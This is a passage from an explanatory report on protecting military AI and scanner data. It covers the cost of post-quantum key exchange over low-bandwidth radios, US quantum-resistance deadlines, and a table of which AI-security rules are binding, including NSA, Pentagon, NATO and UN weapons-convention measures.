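An attacker has to break both methods to get the key. If the December weaknesses affect elliptic curves, pairing a lattice method with an elliptic curve would add little protection, and a method based on error-correcting codes would be a better choice than the elliptic curve.

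Post-quantum methods also need larger messages. At its highest security level, ML-KEM sends 1,568 bytes in each direction, compared with 32 for a common elliptic curve method. On a radio that carries 2,400 bits a second, this takes:

2 × 1,568 × 8 ÷ 2,400 ≈ 10 seconds

The elliptic curve method takes about 0.2 seconds. A patrol that connects once a day would hardly notice a ten-second wait, but it would be tiresome before every query at a busy checkpoint. The scanner can avoid most of the delay by agreeing on a key once and using it for several hours.

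Equipment is a bigger problem, because a scanner whose chip can run only the old algorithms needs new hardware. DiMolfetta reports that the NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The agency's 2 December advice has six steps, starting with an inventory of the cryptography in use, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Otto adds that an executive order moved the federal deadline for finishing the switch from 2035 to 2030.

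### Which rules are binding

Many of the rules that deal directly with AI security are only advice, while the firmest requirements apply to computer systems in general.

| Rule | What it asks for | Is it binding? | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance on AI data, 2025 | Encryption, access limits, signed records, secure deletion | No | Not publicly known |
| Pentagon guide to AI cybersecurity risk, 2025 | Adapting the usual security review to AI | No, though the review itself is compulsory | Not publicly known |
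| Pentagon zero trust deadline, 2027 | Zero trust across the department | Yes | Four of 24 audited business programmes had no plan |
| US rule on new cryptography, 2027 | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases | Yes, for national security systems | Takes effect in January |
| US defence act for 2026 | A standard way to assess AI models | Yes, for the Pentagon | Pentagon missed the deadline for setting up the team |
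| NATO labelling standards | Common security labels on data | Only for members that adopt them | Not publicly known |
| UN principle on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Considering protection against hacking | No | No inspection system |

GAO's zero trust figure covers only business systems, so it doesn't show how far weapons or targeting platforms have adopted zero trust. A programme with a plan may also not have carried it out. A more direct test would be to take a few scanners from units without warning and count how many records a laboratory could read.

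Section 1533 of the defence act assigns a new Pentagon team to write the assessment framework. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before the framework is ready, and they propose a pilot data centre with specially secured hardware and software for running military models. They also propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision support systems. Sections 1512 and 1513 of the same act order a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and a security framework for companies that supply AI. The Pentagon is bound to write the policy, but the policy won't protect any records until it is written and enforced.

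NATO's labelling standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778, define the format of a security label and how to attach it to data. With common labels, a German system can apply an American restriction automatically. But a label only indicates who should see a record, and does not protect it unless the receiving system enforces the restriction.

In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that countries developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". A government could follow this principle and still decide against the safeguards. The principle also concerns weapons, so it doesn't clearly cover a watchlist or a system such as Lavender.

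A group of government experts was due to finish proposals for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any new treaty would bind only the countries that ratify it, and ratification usually takes years.
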